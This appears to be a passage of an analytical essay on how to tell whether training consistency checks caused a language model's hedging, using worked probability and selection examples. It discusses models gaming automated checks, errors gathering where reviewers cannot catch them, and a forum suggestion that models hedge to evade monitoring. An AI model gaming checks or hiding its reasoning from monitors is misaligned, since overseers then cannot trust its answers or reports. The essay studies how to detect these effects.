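Rival causes matter because they could produce the pattern without the checks. Suppose that, before looking at the hedges, an outsider puts the chance that checks shaped a model's hedging at 20%. If they did, the pattern would appear 70% of the time. If they didn't, it would still appear 50% of the time, because most exposed questions are yes-or-no questions. These figures are invented, but they show how little the pattern may add. After seeing it, the outsider should raise the probability to

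$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = 0.26.$$

Suppose the outsider compares questions with the same format and topic, and the pattern then appears only 10% of the time without the checks. The same calculation now gives 0.64. The extra hedging may be no larger than before, but the most likely other causes could no longer easily produce it.

If the records show that the developer never used consistency checks in training or to choose between versions, the probability of optimization against the check is zero, whatever the hedges look like. If they show that checks that tolerate hedging made up most of the reward, the starting probability should be well above 20%.

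### Selection without intent

Even a strong case that checks shaped the hedging would not show that the model meant to evade them. Training makes some replies more common than others, according to the reward they earn. A simplified version shows how far this can go. In each round, multiply the frequency of each kind of reply by its reward, then rescale so that the shares add up to one. If $h$ is the share of hedges, $r_H$ the reward for a hedge and $r_C$ the average reward for a commitment, the next share is

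$$h' = \frac{h\,r_H}{h\,r_H + (1-h)\,r_C}.$$

Suppose the model hedges in 5% of its replies to the Bils question and otherwise says yes 60% of the time. Committed answers to two paraphrases agree 52% of the time, so they score 0.52 on average. A hedge always passes but carries a penalty of 0.15, so it scores 0.85. If each round copies replies in proportion to their scores, hedges make up 88% of replies after ten rounds. No check runs on the television station question, so a committed answer scores 1, a hedge scores 0.85, and the share of hedges falls from 5% to 1% over the same ten rounds. Real training adjusts a model's weights instead of copying its replies, but it also favours replies that score higher. The calculation doesn't include a goal or any awareness of the check.

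Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, make a similar argument about AI systems that do safety research. If training rewards a system for work that human reviewers approve, its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. They argue that this can happen even without scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The argument is mainly theoretical and concerns human reviewers rather than consistency checks, but it relies on the same kind of selection.

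To show intent, a tester would need evidence that the model used information about the check. For example, the tester could ask the same question with and without a warning that someone will compare the model's answers. If the model hedged more with the warning, it would be responding to more than the form of the question, though this might still be a learned association rather than a plan. If hedging didn't change, checks during training could still have shaped it, because a learned habit can appear without a warning.

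People sometimes suggest intent with much less evidence. The forum post about Claude repeats a suggestion from Claude Opus 4.6 that newer models might express uncertainty to make their thoughts harder to monitor. The post's only evidence is that Mythos Preview treats questions about its consciousness as adversarial. The material about Claude's character already offers a simpler explanation for the hedges.

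### When the pattern is missing

A tester who finds no extra hedging on exposed questions can't conclude that the checks had no effect, because a model may have learned to hedge on checked questions and then started hedging on the others too. If hedging rises from 10% to 40% on both exposed and unexposed questions, the gap between them stays at zero. The tester can detect the rise only by comparing the model with an earlier copy. An extreme case would be a model that consistency training has led to answer 50% to every question.

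The effect can also disappear because exposure coincides with difficulty. Developers have most reason to use consistency checks where they lack answer keys, and many of those questions are hard. If the checks covered every hard question and no easy one, hedging caused by the checks and hedging caused by difficulty would look identical. Even a less than perfect overlap makes them difficult to separate. If $\rho$ is the correlation between exposure and difficulty, a regression that controls for difficulty has a standard error for exposure that is larger by a factor of

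$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}}.$$

At $\rho = 0.9$ the factor is 2.3, so the tester needs more than five times as many questions to get the same precision as with no correlation. The tester may then learn very little from a result near zero in a small sample.

Outsiders also have to guess which questions faced consistency checks during training. If half the questions did, and an outsider misclassifies a random 30% of each group, a true gap of 20 points in hedging between the groups would appear as only 8 points.

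Finally, a model can respond to a check without hedging. It may learn to repeat the same wrong answer, which would reduce both its hedges and its violations. Or its mistakes may end up mostly on questions that no check covers, as Bowkis and colleagues expect with human reviewers. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on checked questions and 100 on unchecked ones, and training removes 80 of the first group. Unchecked questions now account for 100 of the remaining 120 mistakes, or 83%, although the model does no worse on them than before. If the mistakes on unchecked questions had instead risen to 150, the checks might have made the model worse there. A tester has to grade the unchecked answers against an answer key and compare the number of mistakes with the number before training to tell these cases apart.
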